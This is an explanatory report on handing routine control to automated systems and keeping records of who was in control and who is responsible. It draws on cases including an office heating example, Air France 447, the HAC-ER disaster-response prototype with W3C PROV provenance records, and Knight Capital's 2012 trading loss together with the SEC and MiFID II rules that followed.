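# Delegating routine control to automated systems and recording who was in control and who is responsible

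## What it means to delegate control and to record it

Delegating control means giving a person or a system a task and the authority to act on it within limits. People have always delegated to one another, and for about a century they have also delegated to machines. An autopilot holds a course, trading software sends orders to exchanges, and a car keeps itself in lane. More recently, AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses the steps towards a goal, have begun to edit code, run commands and pay for goods. Most of this work is routine control, which consists of the frequent, ordinary decisions that keep a task going and that nobody approves one by one.

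Delegating routine control to automated systems saves people a great deal of attention, but it can make accidents harder to investigate. If no person decided to close a valve or send an order, nobody can remember why it happened. Investigators then depend on a control record, which is stored data showing who or what was in control at each moment and under what authority. Whether anyone has to answer for the harm can depend on whether this record exists and contains the right information.

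### Cause, control, responsibility and liability

In an invented example, a program controls the heating in an office building, reading the temperature sensors and adjusting the valves once a minute. The building's manager sets the targets at 20 °C during working hours and no lower than 12 °C at night. A contractor maintains the sensors and installs software updates. The manager is the delegator, the person who hands over the task and on whose behalf the system acts. One day in January, the contractor replaces a sensor in the north wing and mounts the new one above a computer cabinet that gives off heat all night. That night the sensor reads 16 °C while the rest of the wing drops below freezing, so the program leaves the heating valves shut. A pipe bursts, and the water ruins a tenant's archive.

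The flood had many causes, including the frost, the cabinet, the sensor's position and the shut valves. Control is narrower than causation and covers only who or what could steer the outcome at the time. The program had routine control of the valves. The manager kept the right to override the program, which means to replace or cancel what it was doing, and could have opened the valves from a phone. But the phone showed 16 °C, and at three in the morning the manager had no reason to look at it.

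Responsibility means being the one whom others can fairly ask to answer for an outcome, and the contractor is the obvious candidate here. Liability is a legal duty to pay or bear a penalty. If the lease makes the owner pay for any water damage, the owner is liable, even though the owner touched nothing and knew nothing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that some civil liability requires only a fairly simple causal link to the harm, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention and a real opportunity to act otherwise. Accountability is an arrangement under which someone must explain an outcome and bear consequences for it, such as a clause obliging the contractor to report on every fault within a week.

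### Why people hand over routine control, and how much of it

The manager could in principle set the valves by hand, but fifty rooms would need 72,000 adjustments a day, and the right setting changes whenever the sun moves or a meeting room fills up. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gives the example of sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor tower. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, the control system should leave idle lifts waiting there, and it should stop doing so the week after. No human dispatcher could keep up with the speed and the number of variables. In other cases, Matthias adds, the machine has better information than the person supposed to supervise it.

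Fatigue is another problem for people who monitor automated systems. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of design standards from the US aviation regulator, notes that people get worse at spotting a signal as uneventful background events come faster. Monitoring is the job left to the operator, but someone who has watched a thousand correct valve adjustments is poorly prepared to notice a wrong one. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) stresses that automation changes people's work rather than just reducing it. People's manual skills may also decline when automation does the work, so the FAA's standard warns against designs that require a person to take over using those skills.

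Control can be delegated to different degrees. According to the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), the grading of automation began with a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operated undersea work. In the version that the FAA prints, the system offers no help at the first level. At the next three, it lists the options, narrows them to a few, or suggests one. At the fifth level, it acts once the user agrees, and at the sixth, it announces what it will do and allows a limited time for a veto. At the seventh, it acts first and informs the user afterwards. At the eighth, it informs the user only on request, and at the ninth, only when it determines that this is necessary. At the tenth, it acts without human intervention.

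Replacing approval with a veto changes what happens when the manager is asleep. A heating program that needs approval does nothing, while one that the manager can only override goes ahead. An investigator therefore needs different evidence in the two cases. A system that waits for approval should leave a record of who approved what. If the manager could only override the system, the investigator has to establish whether anybody was awake, informed and able to stop the action.

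*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) defines five levels, each named after the role left to the user. An operator directs every action, a collaborator shares the planning and the work, and a consultant supplies expertise and preferences when the agent asks. An approver hears from the agent only when it fails, reaches a risky step or needs permission. An observer can only read activity logs and press an emergency off switch. The paper lists as an open problem how to stop approvers from disengaging and giving meaningless approvals. A user who approves every request controls the agent in little more than a formal sense.

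One system can also have different levels of automation for different tasks. The heating program may move valves without asking but still need approval to drain the boiler. The FAA recommends that automation only make suggestions for decisions with more uncertainty and risk, and it asks designers to make clear at all times whether the person or the computer is supposed to be doing a task. That requirement applies to the display, but the record should include the same information.

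### What a control record must contain

Many logs record little more than an action and a time, such as "valve 14 shut, 03:12". That is enough information to repair a valve, but an investigator needs more to work out who should be held responsible for a flood.

| Field | Entry in the heating log | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Valve program, north wing | Whether a person or a program acted |
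| Authority | Manager's settings of 4 January: valves may shut above 12 °C | Whether the actor stayed within its limits |
| Action | Valve 14 held shut on a reading of 16 °C | What happened, and on what information |
| Time | 03:12:00, building clock | The order of events |
| Software version | 4.2, installed by the contractor on 9 January | Whether an update changed the behaviour |
| Who could have intervened | Duty manager, by phone; no alarm sent | Whether anyone had a real chance to override |

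The actor and the authority need separate entries because they are easily confused. In software systems, authority usually takes the form of a credential, which is digital proof, such as a token, that its holder may perform certain actions. A credential's scope is the set of actions, resources and time limits it allows. If the contractor logs in with the manager's password, a log that stores only the credential will record the manager as the actor. When a task passes from a person to an agent and then to another agent, each handover in this delegation chain needs its own entry. Provenance, the record of which data, steps and people a result came from, extends the same idea to information. Recorded times are useful only if the clocks agree. The FAA's standard recommends that warning systems identify the first alarm in a series, since it often points to the source of the problem.

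Designers are most likely to leave out the last row of the table, "who could have intervened", because it depends on who was on duty, what their screen showed and how many seconds they had, and is not itself an event.

Liability for a plane crash can depend on whether anyone can prove that the autopilot was on. *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015) traced American lawsuits over autopilots and found that plaintiffs could rarely prove this, because a crash destroys most of the evidence. In one exception, *Federal Insurance Co. v. Piper Aircraft Corp.*, the evidence was enough to show that the autopilot had been on and had malfunctioned when it should have disengaged, and an appeals court upheld the verdict against the manufacturer. The paper concluded that a claim of negligence by the manufacturer is likely to succeed with physical evidence but is extremely hard to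 prove without it.

### Making tampering visible

A record that someone can edit without being noticed is weak evidence, particularly when it might incriminate the people who keep it. Hash chaining is a common remedy. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. With a good function, nobody can feasibly construct a second text with the same hash.

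To chain a log, the software computes each entry's hash from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash. In symbols, hₙ = H(eₙ ‖ hₙ₋₁), where eₙ is the text of entry n, H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by". Suppose the contractor later changes the 03:12 reading from 16 °C to 11 °C, so that the program seems to have failed to respond to the cold. The altered entry's hash no longer matches the stored one, which was used to compute the 03:13 entry's hash, so anyone who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch.

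A forger could also recompute every later hash, leaving no break in the chain, so someone outside the system needs to hold a copy of the latest hash. If the system sends that hash to the building's insurer every midnight, the forger would have to alter the insurer's copy too. Entries written since the last midnight can still be altered undetected until the next hash is sent.

Chaining protects an entry only after it is written, so it does not ensure that the entry is true. The misplaced sensor put 16 °C into the log while the wing was freezing, and the chain will preserve that wrong number. It will also preserve the manager's name if the contractor borrowed the manager's password, and it cannot reveal an event that nobody logged. The log's accuracy and completeness still depend on the sensors, the logins and the choice of what to log.

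### The responsibility gap

The heating program in the example follows fixed rules. Suppose the owner replaces it with one that learns, and the new program learns to let the north wing go cold at night because nobody ever complained. Matthias argues that machines that learn cause harms that nobody can justly be held responsible for.

Matthias starts from the premise that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. The maker of an ordinary machine transfers control to the user through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. A user who then switches it on accepts the consequences, but the maker is responsible if the machine does not work as specified. For example, someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes,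 the maker is responsible.

A learning machine does not fit this division because its behaviour after some months depends on what has happened around it. Matthias imagines a lift that has adapted itself to a building's traffic and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making them miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted that behaviour and the operator could not control it. Better engineering will not remove the problem, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias calls such cases the responsibility gap.

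The obvious reply to Matthias's responsibility gap is that somebody chose to install the system. An owner who puts a learning controller in charge of a building full of water pipes, knowing that it will sometimes get things wrong, has knowingly taken a risk. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare this to a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin and cannot then blame the coin. Matthias partly answers this by arguing that society often has no simpler and safer system to choose. That is plausible for traffic control or planetary exploration, but much less so for office heating, where a plain thermostat would have done. The gap therefore looks real but narrower than Matthias made it.

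### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn that reply into a design standard. They were writing about autonomous weapons, after campaigners and governments had demanded "meaningful human control" over them without a detailed theory of what the phrase meant. For them, a person's mere presence is not enough, especially if that person presses a button by reflex when a light goes on. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

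The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the facts on which those reasons bear, so that it would have acted differently if the reasons or the facts had been different. An image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies failed this condition because it was responding to the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. The heating program fails in much the same way, because it tracks the warmth of a computer cabinet.

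The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly blame them for its effects. The idea comes from ordinary moral judgement, which traces a drunk driver's responsibility back to the decision to drink, even if the driver was incapable of control at the moment of the crash. The same person has to meet both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody does, because the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for it, while the commanders accept the responsibility but overrate the weapon. A contractor who knows how sensors go wrong and a manager who trusts the screen could easily end up in the same position.

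Records help more with tracing than with tracking. Training certificates and signed handovers can show who understood the system and who had accepted a duty. Tracking concerns what the system would have done in circumstances that never arose, so an investigator needs tests as well as a log to assess it.

The trouble with the account is that it does not settle whose reasons count, which of them are relevant or how much responsiveness is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that the answers depend on context and disputed norms. The tenant wants a dry archive, while the owner wants a low gas bill. A program that saves gas at some risk to the pipes is under meaningful human control if the owner's reasons count, but perhaps not if the tenant's do. A regulator would have to choose between them before using the conditions to decide a case.

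### The moral crumple zone

In practice, blame may not fall where it should. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, observes that it tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's version, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

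The idea builds on Elish and Tim Hwang's history of autopilots. Lawrence Sperry's autopilot first flew successfully in 1913. By 1947 a US military aircraft could cross the Atlantic entirely under automatic control while most of the crew played cards and read. Elish and Hwang found that legal responsibility mostly did not move towards the designers over those decades. When lawsuits over autopilots began in the 1950s, the defendants were typically airlines, and courts applied existing law to the new machines without much disruption. In *Klein v. United States* the court blamed a pilot for leaving the autopilot off. In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta Corp.* the autopilot's maker escaped liability for an unguarded switch because its manual had warned about it. Federal rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft. They also require an autopilot to leave the pilot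 three seconds in cruise, and one second on approach, to correct a malfunction. Elish and Hwang knew of no studies that supported those figures.

Elish points out that under such certification, an autopilot that hands over control within the permitted time has officially worked, so anything that goes wrong afterward can only be counted as the pilot's failure.

Elish's main case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the Airbus A330 switched to a mode without its usual stall protection. One pilot pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down. The two control sticks gave no feedback about each other, so at one point one pilot was pushing forward while the other pulled back, and neither knew. When the aircraft's angle became extreme, the computer treated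 the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. The warning came back each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze. The official investigation described a combination of factors, including training and the design of the system's feedback, but American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. Elish finds a similar pattern in coverage of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the operators who shut off the cooling pumps had no direct indicator of the relevant water level.

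Elish does not claim that this always happens. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer, and by then months of inquiry had found the manufacturer at fault. A harder objection is that calling blame "misattributed" assumes we already know where it belongs. Researchers have since run experiments on how people assign such blame, but these cannot show where the blame belongs, and on flight 447 even the courts disagreed. In 2023 a French court acquitted Air France and Airbus. It found errors of "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On 21 May 2026 the Paris appeals court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and imposed the maximum fine of €225,000 each. The presiding judge said of the pilots that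 "nothing can be held against them", according to Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal, Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reported.

Searchers had recovered the flight recorders from the seabed in 2011, long before either trial. The two courts could draw on the same recorded flight and reached opposite verdicts, because they disagreed about how far back the chain of causes ran. Even a good record leaves that argument to be had, which is a reason to keep four questions apart in any case of delegated control:

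1. What did the delegator hand over, and within what limits?
2. What did the system record?
3. What did the record show when something went wrong?
4. Whom did courts, regulators, employers or the public hold responsible?

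## A disaster-response prototype that recorded the origin of each decision

Some computer scientists have tried to build a system whose records could answer those four questions from the start. *Human-Agent Collectives* (Jennings, Moreau and colleagues, 2014) describes teams of people and agents, meaning software that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. These teams come together for a task and disband when it is finished, and no member is permanently in charge. In many cases people decide and the software offers suggestions, but in automatic parking and algorithmic trading the roles are reversed. Control can also shift during a task because a person has something more urgent to do or an agent meets a situation it cannot handle.

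Besides forming teams quickly and motivating volunteers, the article discusses two problems that concern control and records of it. The first is flexible autonomy, in which agents sometimes act without consulting anyone and at other times work under close human guidance. The second is an accountable information infrastructure, which lets people audit a decision afterwards by tracing the information from the sensor or person that supplied it, through the steps that combined it with other data, to the action. A manual is enough to establish who was supposed to be in control only if the division of labour never changes, so flexible autonomy requires a record made at the time.

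The article's main example is the aftermath of a natural disaster. Firefighters, aid organisations, reporters and residents all collect information, and its quality varies a lot. Within two weeks of the Fukushima nuclear accident, for instance, local people had built and set up more than 500 Geiger counters and were uploading the readings. A coordinator has to send people into danger based on such data, usually without time to check where each item came from.

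### What the prototype handed to software

In *A Disaster Response System based on Human-Agent Collectives*, Ramchurn, Huynh and colleagues developed the idea into a working prototype, HAC-ER, through design workshops, lab studies and field trials with experts and volunteers. Software handled the routine work of sorting reports from the public and trusted organisations, planning drone flights, and planning tasks for responders on the ground. Another part tracked where the information passed between these tasks came from.

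The prototype combined crowdsourcing with machine learning to pick out the most important reports. Contributors make mistakes, and some lie. In *Trustworthy Human-AI Partnerships*, Ramchurn, Stein and Jennings recall that during the crowdsourced relief effort in Haiti in 2010, some people misreported the number or condition of people in a settlement to influence where resources went. They note that Bayesian methods can estimate how reliable each contributor is and discount the unreliable ones, but warn that filtering may be difficult if most of the input is malicious.

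*A Study of Human-Agent Collaboration for Multi-UAV Task Allocation in Dynamic Environments* (Ramchurn, Fischer and colleagues, 2015) describes four degrees of delegation in drone planning. With teleoperation, a pilot steers and the drone only maintains its altitude and speed. With waypoints, a commander picks the places and the drone avoids obstacles on the way. With region scanning, the commander marks an area and several drones plan their own paths across it. With flexible coordination, the commander only lists the tasks, and the drones divide them among themselves and reallocate them if a drone fails. These arrangements can overlap. A pilot who sees the weather getting worse can bring a drone home at short notice, regardless of the commander's plan. A log that contained only that plan would then show the wrong person as being in control.

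The drones divide the tasks using an algorithm called max-sum. It treats drones and tasks as points in a network and links each drone to the tasks it could take. The value of an assignment depends on the task's priority, the travel time and how well the drone suits the job. Messages then pass back and forth along the links. The message from task j to drone i, written rⱼᵢ(x), gives the best total value available in that part of the network if drone i makes choice x and the other drones choose as well as they can. Each drone adds up its incoming messages and makes the choice with the highest sum:

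xᵢ* = arg maxₓ Σⱼ rⱼᵢ(x)

An operator who disagrees with the result clicks on a drone and then on a different task. The software deletes that drone's links to all other tasks and repeats the calculation. Suppose the software has sent drone A to a bridge, B to a school and C to a clinic. If the operator moves A to the school, A stays there and the software divides the bridge and the clinic between B and C. When a drone drops out, the software proposes a new plan, which the operators check, change if they want to and put into effect. The monitoring screen distinguishes paths the operators set by hand from those the algorithm chose, so it also works as a simple record of who was in control.

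In Jennings and colleagues' scenario, responders on the ground have similar freedom. They can accept a plan as it stands, add a stop on the way, or object that it leaves out a more important task, and the software then plans again.

Changing a plan gives an operator weaker control than forbidding an action. Bradshaw, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Policy-Based Coordination in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, had already used policies that limit what agents may do and that people could change while the system was running. Software outside the agent enforces these policies, so a faulty or malicious agent cannot exempt itself. An operator who moves drone A has no such protection and depends on the planner to keep the change.

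### What the drone trials found

Ramchurn, Fischer and colleagues tested the drone planner on 20 pairs of people from various university departments. One member of each pair planned flights for six simulated drones while the other watched the camera feeds, and the pair had up to ten minutes to find 20 hidden targets. Each pair did this four times, with and without max-sum's help, and with and without the loss of three drones during the search.

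| Average per run | Planning by hand | Planning with max-sum |
|---|---|---|
| Assignments made by hand, no drones lost | 27.4 | 5.7 |
| Assignments made by hand, three drones lost | 24.5 | 4.9 |
| Planner's workload score, no drones lost | 28.9 | 35.2 |
| Planner's workload score, three drones lost | 31.0 | 29.9 |
| Tasks completed, three drones lost | 2.6 | 5.9 |

The software saved planners effort when drones dropped out, with those who had its help making 32 fewer mouse clicks on average. They did not find significantly more targets, whether or not they lost drones. Planners with the software also completed more tasks, but results varied greatly between pairs, and the difference was statistically significant only for tasks at a single point, not for tasks overall.

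On NASA's workload questionnaire, planners rated the assisted runs as more demanding when nothing went wrong and only slightly less demanding when drones failed. These scores support only a modest version of the claim in the paper's abstract that the system lowered workloads in re-planning. The planners had handed over most of the decisions, but the interviews suggest that checking them kept the workload up. One participant described watching each new allocation "from the corner of my eye", and another said that the plans were usually right but still needed changing sometimes.

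With each planning method, every pair did the run without losses first, and performance fell over the session, which the researchers attributed to fatigue. This makes it harder to compare runs with and without losses. The comparison between planning by hand and planning with max-sum is more reliable because half the pairs began with each method.

Pairs also spent less time planning together before launch when they had the software, although this result barely reached statistical significance. One camera operator wanted the screen to flash when a drone identified a target, apparently believing, wrongly, that the drones could recognise targets. Findings like these matter for Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition because someone who misjudges what a system can do is poorly equipped to take responsibility for what it does.

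### The PROV data model

Luc Moreau, one of HAC-ER's developers, also co-edited *PROV-DM* (2013), a general format for recording where things come from. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published it. According to the metadata organisation Dublin Core, a preparatory group collected use cases and requirements in 2009 and 2010, and W3C released twelve PROV documents on 30 April 2013.

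The model has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a photograph, a map or an order. An activity, such as drawing a map, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. A PROV agent is anything that bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. The term covers people and organisations as well as running software.

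Relations connect these types. An activity "used" one entity, and another entity "was generated by" it. An entity "was derived from" an earlier one if the earlier one influenced it. An activity can use an entity without its output being derived from that entity. In W3C's example, a painter mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas, so the activity used the paint but the picture does not derive from it. An activity "was associated with" a PROV agent that had a role in it, and the record can specify the role and any plan the agent was following. One PROV agent "acted on behalf of" another, and PROV uses this relation to represent each link in a delegation chain.

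All these links point from a result back towards its source. A derivation chain cannot loop, because nothing can derive from something that came later, so anyone who follows a recorded chain backwards eventually reaches its beginning.

### Tracing an order to the wrong building

Suppose that after an earthquake a resident posts that people are trapped at 14 Mill Lane. They are really at 14 Mill Road, on the other side of the river. A responder goes to Mill Lane and finds an empty warehouse. The system has recorded five activities:

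| Time | Activity | Used | Generated | Was associated with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:10 | Posting | Nothing recorded | Report | Resident |
| 09:25 | Sorting | Report | Map marker | Sorting program; volunteer, who confirmed the marker |
| 09:40 | Planning | Map marker, list of responders | Draft plan | Planning program |
| 09:42 | Approval | Draft plan | Approved plan | Coordinator |
| 09:43 | Dispatch | Approved plan | Order to the responder | Dispatch program |

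In PROV's terms, the order was derived from the approved plan, the approved plan from the draft, the draft from the map marker and the marker from the report. The planning and dispatch programs acted on behalf of the coordinator, who acted on behalf of the fire service. The volunteer acted on behalf of an aid organisation.

At 10:05 the responder radios that the building is empty, and an investigator works backwards from the order. No person approved the order, because the dispatch program sent it on the coordinator's behalf. It came from a plan that the coordinator approved at 09:42. The planning program had drafted that plan from a map marker, which the volunteer had confirmed at 09:25 on the basis of the resident's report. The volunteer had therefore confirmed only the location, and the coordinator had approved sending someone there without having chosen it. If the system had kept only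 the order, the record would have named only the coordinator.

The investigator then follows the links forward from the report to find what else depends on it. Suppose the same marker also led to a drone flight over Mill Lane and an order for a stretcher van. Somebody needs to cancel both and withdraw the marker. PROV records the withdrawal as an "invalidation" and the time it happened, after which no activity should use the marker.

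The number of decisions this search finds depends on how finely the software recorded them. For example, the draft plan might contain twelve assignments. If the software recorded the plan as a single entity, all twelve resulting orders appear to depend on the bad report, including one that correctly sent a team to the hospital. The search no longer returns the hospital order if each assignment has its own entry.

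The finer record can still miss how one task affects another. The planner assigned responders to all the tasks at once, so the false alarm may have taken the nearest team away from the hospital. It is debatable whether the hospital order then derives from the report. PROV requires some influence for a derivation, but W3C deliberately does not specify the exact conditions. The programmers who write the recording software have to decide what counts, probably long before the emergency happens.

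### Understanding, honesty and scale

The record can show that the coordinator approved twelve assignments within two minutes, or about ten seconds each. It could also show whether the coordinator had opened the original report, but not what the coordinator understood. Ramchurn, Fischer and colleagues had logs of how people used the drone planner, but needed interviews to learn that some participants doubted its plans. An inquiry into the Mill Lane order would likewise have to question the coordinator and find out what the screen displayed. It would also need a causal model of the events to determine whether a more careful check would have changed the outcome.

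Like the heating log, the record depends on complete and honest entries. If the coordinator redirected the responder by radio and nobody logged the call, the record would still trace the responder's actions to the approved plan. *Constraints of the PROV Data Model* (De Nies, 2013) describes checks that a provenance record forms a consistent history. These checks can catch a plan that used the map marker after it was withdrawn, because any use of an entity must come before its invalidation, but they can't catch a false entry that is consistent with the others. An "acted on behalf of" entry is also only someone's claim, and proving the authority behind it requires something like a signed credential.

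PROV offers some help with disputed records. A bundle is a named set of provenance statements that can have its own provenance, including who wrote it and when. If the fire service and the aid organisation keep separate bundles, an investigator can compare them for disagreements. The comparison is much less useful if one organisation copied its entries from the other.

Jennings and colleagues acknowledged several of these problems in 2014. They noted that work on provenance generally assumed complete and accurate records, but human activity is hard to capture and communication delays can leave gaps. People also struggle to understand very detailed records. The researchers suggested using probabilities to represent uncertainty about what happened and collapsing common patterns into simpler ones. That would probably help the people running a rescue, but probabilities are awkward evidence against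 an individual. If there is a 70% chance that the volunteer confirmed the marker, it makes sense to recheck the map, but that probability is a poor reason to discipline the volunteer.

Looking back at the framework, Ramchurn, Stein and Jennings add that provenance records become hard to analyse in large systems that produce a lot of data every second. They argue that when people and machines label an image or make a plan together, it may be difficult to attribute liability unless the system tracks all the data and decisions. They also concede that the framework did not address the ethics of tracking human activity. Complete tracking would help an investigator, but it would also mean monitoring volunteers and disaster victims who may know little about what happens to their data.

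Researchers evaluated HAC-ER in workshops, lab studies and trials, so nobody used its records to assign responsibility for a real injury. If the responder had been hurt at Mill Lane, the PROV record would have listed the resident, the volunteer, the coordinator and the two organisations without ranking their responsibility. In W3C's own example of a delegation chain, a student acts for a supervisor, the supervisor for a department chair and the chair for a university. W3C states that all of them are responsible in some way, but that the model does not specify to what degree.

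## Trading algorithms: the Knight Capital loss and order records that name the decision-maker

Automated trading systems have caused large losses, and regulators have had to decide who is responsible for them. On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost control of software that sent its share orders to the exchanges. In about 45 minutes the software traded more than 397 million shares that nobody had meant to buy or sell, and Knight eventually lost over $460 million.

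Knight handled roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, reconstructed the failure in its 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

### How the router lost count

Knight had delegated the routine work of sending out share orders to a high-speed system called SMARS. Other parts of Knight's software passed SMARS a "parent" order, for example to buy 1,000 shares for a customer. SMARS then sent one or more smaller "child" orders to wherever the shares were available.

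SMARS still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used to count the shares traded for each parent order and stop sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would now keep sending child orders even after the parent order was filled. This did no harm while the function was unused, but the code stayed on Knight's live servers.

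In 2012 Knight wrote new code to let its customers take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting that determined which function handled an order. Setting the flag to "yes" started the new function on servers that had the new code, but still started Power Peg on any server that didn't.

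Knight began installing the code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work.

The first warnings were automated emails that one of Knight's internal systems began sending at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when SMARS received some orders for pre-market trading. The emails mentioned SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". The system sent 97 of them to a group of employees before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

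After the opening, seven servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which would fill a parent order for 1,000 shares and then keep buying. Another part of Knight's software recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but that information never reached SMARS.

Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working, presumably because they suspected the latest change. Orders then triggered Power Peg on those servers too, making the problem worse.

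| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | SEC's figure |
|---|---|
| Parent orders that the faulty code processed | 212 |
| Child orders sent | Millions |
| Completed trades | Over 4 million, in 154 stocks |
| Shares traded | More than 397 million |
| Shares bought and left on Knight's hands | About $3.5 billion, in 80 stocks |
| Shares sold that Knight did not own | About $3.15 billion, in 74 stocks |
| Eventual loss | Over $460 million |
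| Civil penalty | $12 million |

Knight's trading also affected other traders. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% during those 45 minutes and Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. Some traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones. Knight paid the penalty to the US Treasury, not to the traders who got worse prices.

### What the trade records could establish

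The records were detailed enough to identify the firm, the stocks and the times, and to link over four million trades to 212 orders and one outdated piece of code. The SEC therefore had no difficulty showing that an automated system had been in control, which plaintiffs in the autopilot lawsuits often could not prove.

Some of the order records were false, though. Many of the unintended orders were short sales, meaning sales of shares that the seller does not own. US rules require brokers to mark these orders "short", but Knight's were marked "long", which indicated that Knight owned the shares.

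Knight's staff also had poor information during the failure. The unwanted shares collected in the 33 Account, which held, among other things, trades that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of any parent order. Because the account mixed positions from several sources, staff could not quickly work out where the new ones were coming from. Knight had given the account a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. Senior staff did see positions piling up when the market opened, but their monitoring tool, PMON, gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so users had to know them already. PMON also fell behind when trading was heavy.

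None of this shows who should have noticed the problem. The technician missed a server, but no colleague was assigned to check the work. Someone had left Power Peg in place in 2003, and someone had moved its counter in 2005. The email log shows that 97 warnings arrived, but nobody was assigned to read them promptly. The senior staff watching PMON saw that something was wrong but could not tell what.

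The SEC blamed a missing procedure and did not name any individual in its order, including the technician who forgot to copy a file. That technician would have been an obvious candidate for Elish's moral crumple zone. The SEC found that a simple written requirement to double-check the installation could have prevented the event. It could focus on the procedure partly because the law it was enforcing placed the duty on the firm.

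### The US market access rule

The SEC adopted that law, Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010. It applies to brokers with direct access to the exchanges, whether they trade for customers, let customers trade through them or trade with their own money. A broker must maintain controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of that access. The controls must block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price or size or because they duplicate others. The broker must keep a written description of its controls and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply.

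Most of Knight's controls checked orders before they reached SMARS. No control compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. One control stopped orders from being priced more than 9.5% away from the best price on the market, but it did not cover the 212 parent orders, which Knight had received before the opening and intended for the opening auction. PMON showed trades only after they had happened. The SEC concluded that Knight needed a control at the last point before an order left for the market.

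The SEC found that Knight had been in breach since at least 14 July 2011, when firms first had to comply. On that view, Knight would have been breaking the rule even if the technician had updated all eight servers. The regulator did not need to settle who had caused the accident or show that anybody at Knight knew about the breach. It called the violations wilful, but under US securities law people act wilfully if they know what they are doing, even if they don't know it is against the rules. This is much easier to prove than the knowledge and control that Matthias requires for responsibility.

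Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data from a weekend exercise after the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but it did not consider more broadly whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

The rule requires a particular person to act only in the annual certificate. Knight's chief executive signed it in March 2012, after eight senior employees had signed similar statements. The certificate stated that Knight had "processes" to comply, when it should have stated that the controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that the chief executive sincerely believed the controls were adequate. But the internal reviews had never considered whether SMARS might malfunction. The signature identified someone accountable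 for the controls, but that person was badly placed to understand the risk, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires that understanding.

Besides paying the penalty, Knight had to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and risk controls. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so it probably mattered more as a warning to other brokers than as a punishment.

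### Europe's fields for the person and the algorithm

The European Union also places duties on firms, but it requires order records to identify the decision-maker too. Its main rulebook for financial markets, MiFID II, has applied since January 2018. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/580* (2017) requires exchanges and other trading venues to keep details of every order. Field 4 identifies the person or algorithm inside the firm that made the investment decision, and field 5 identifies the one responsible for executing it. Firms also give regulators both pieces of information in fields 57 and 59 of their reports on completed trades.

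The investment decision is the choice to buy or sell a particular share, bond or other instrument. Execution is how the firm carries out that choice. The British regulator, the FCA, has kept the EU text in its handbook. Under its *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for execution of a transaction*, the firm names the person or algorithm that chooses the trading venue, the firm that will receive the order or any other condition of execution.

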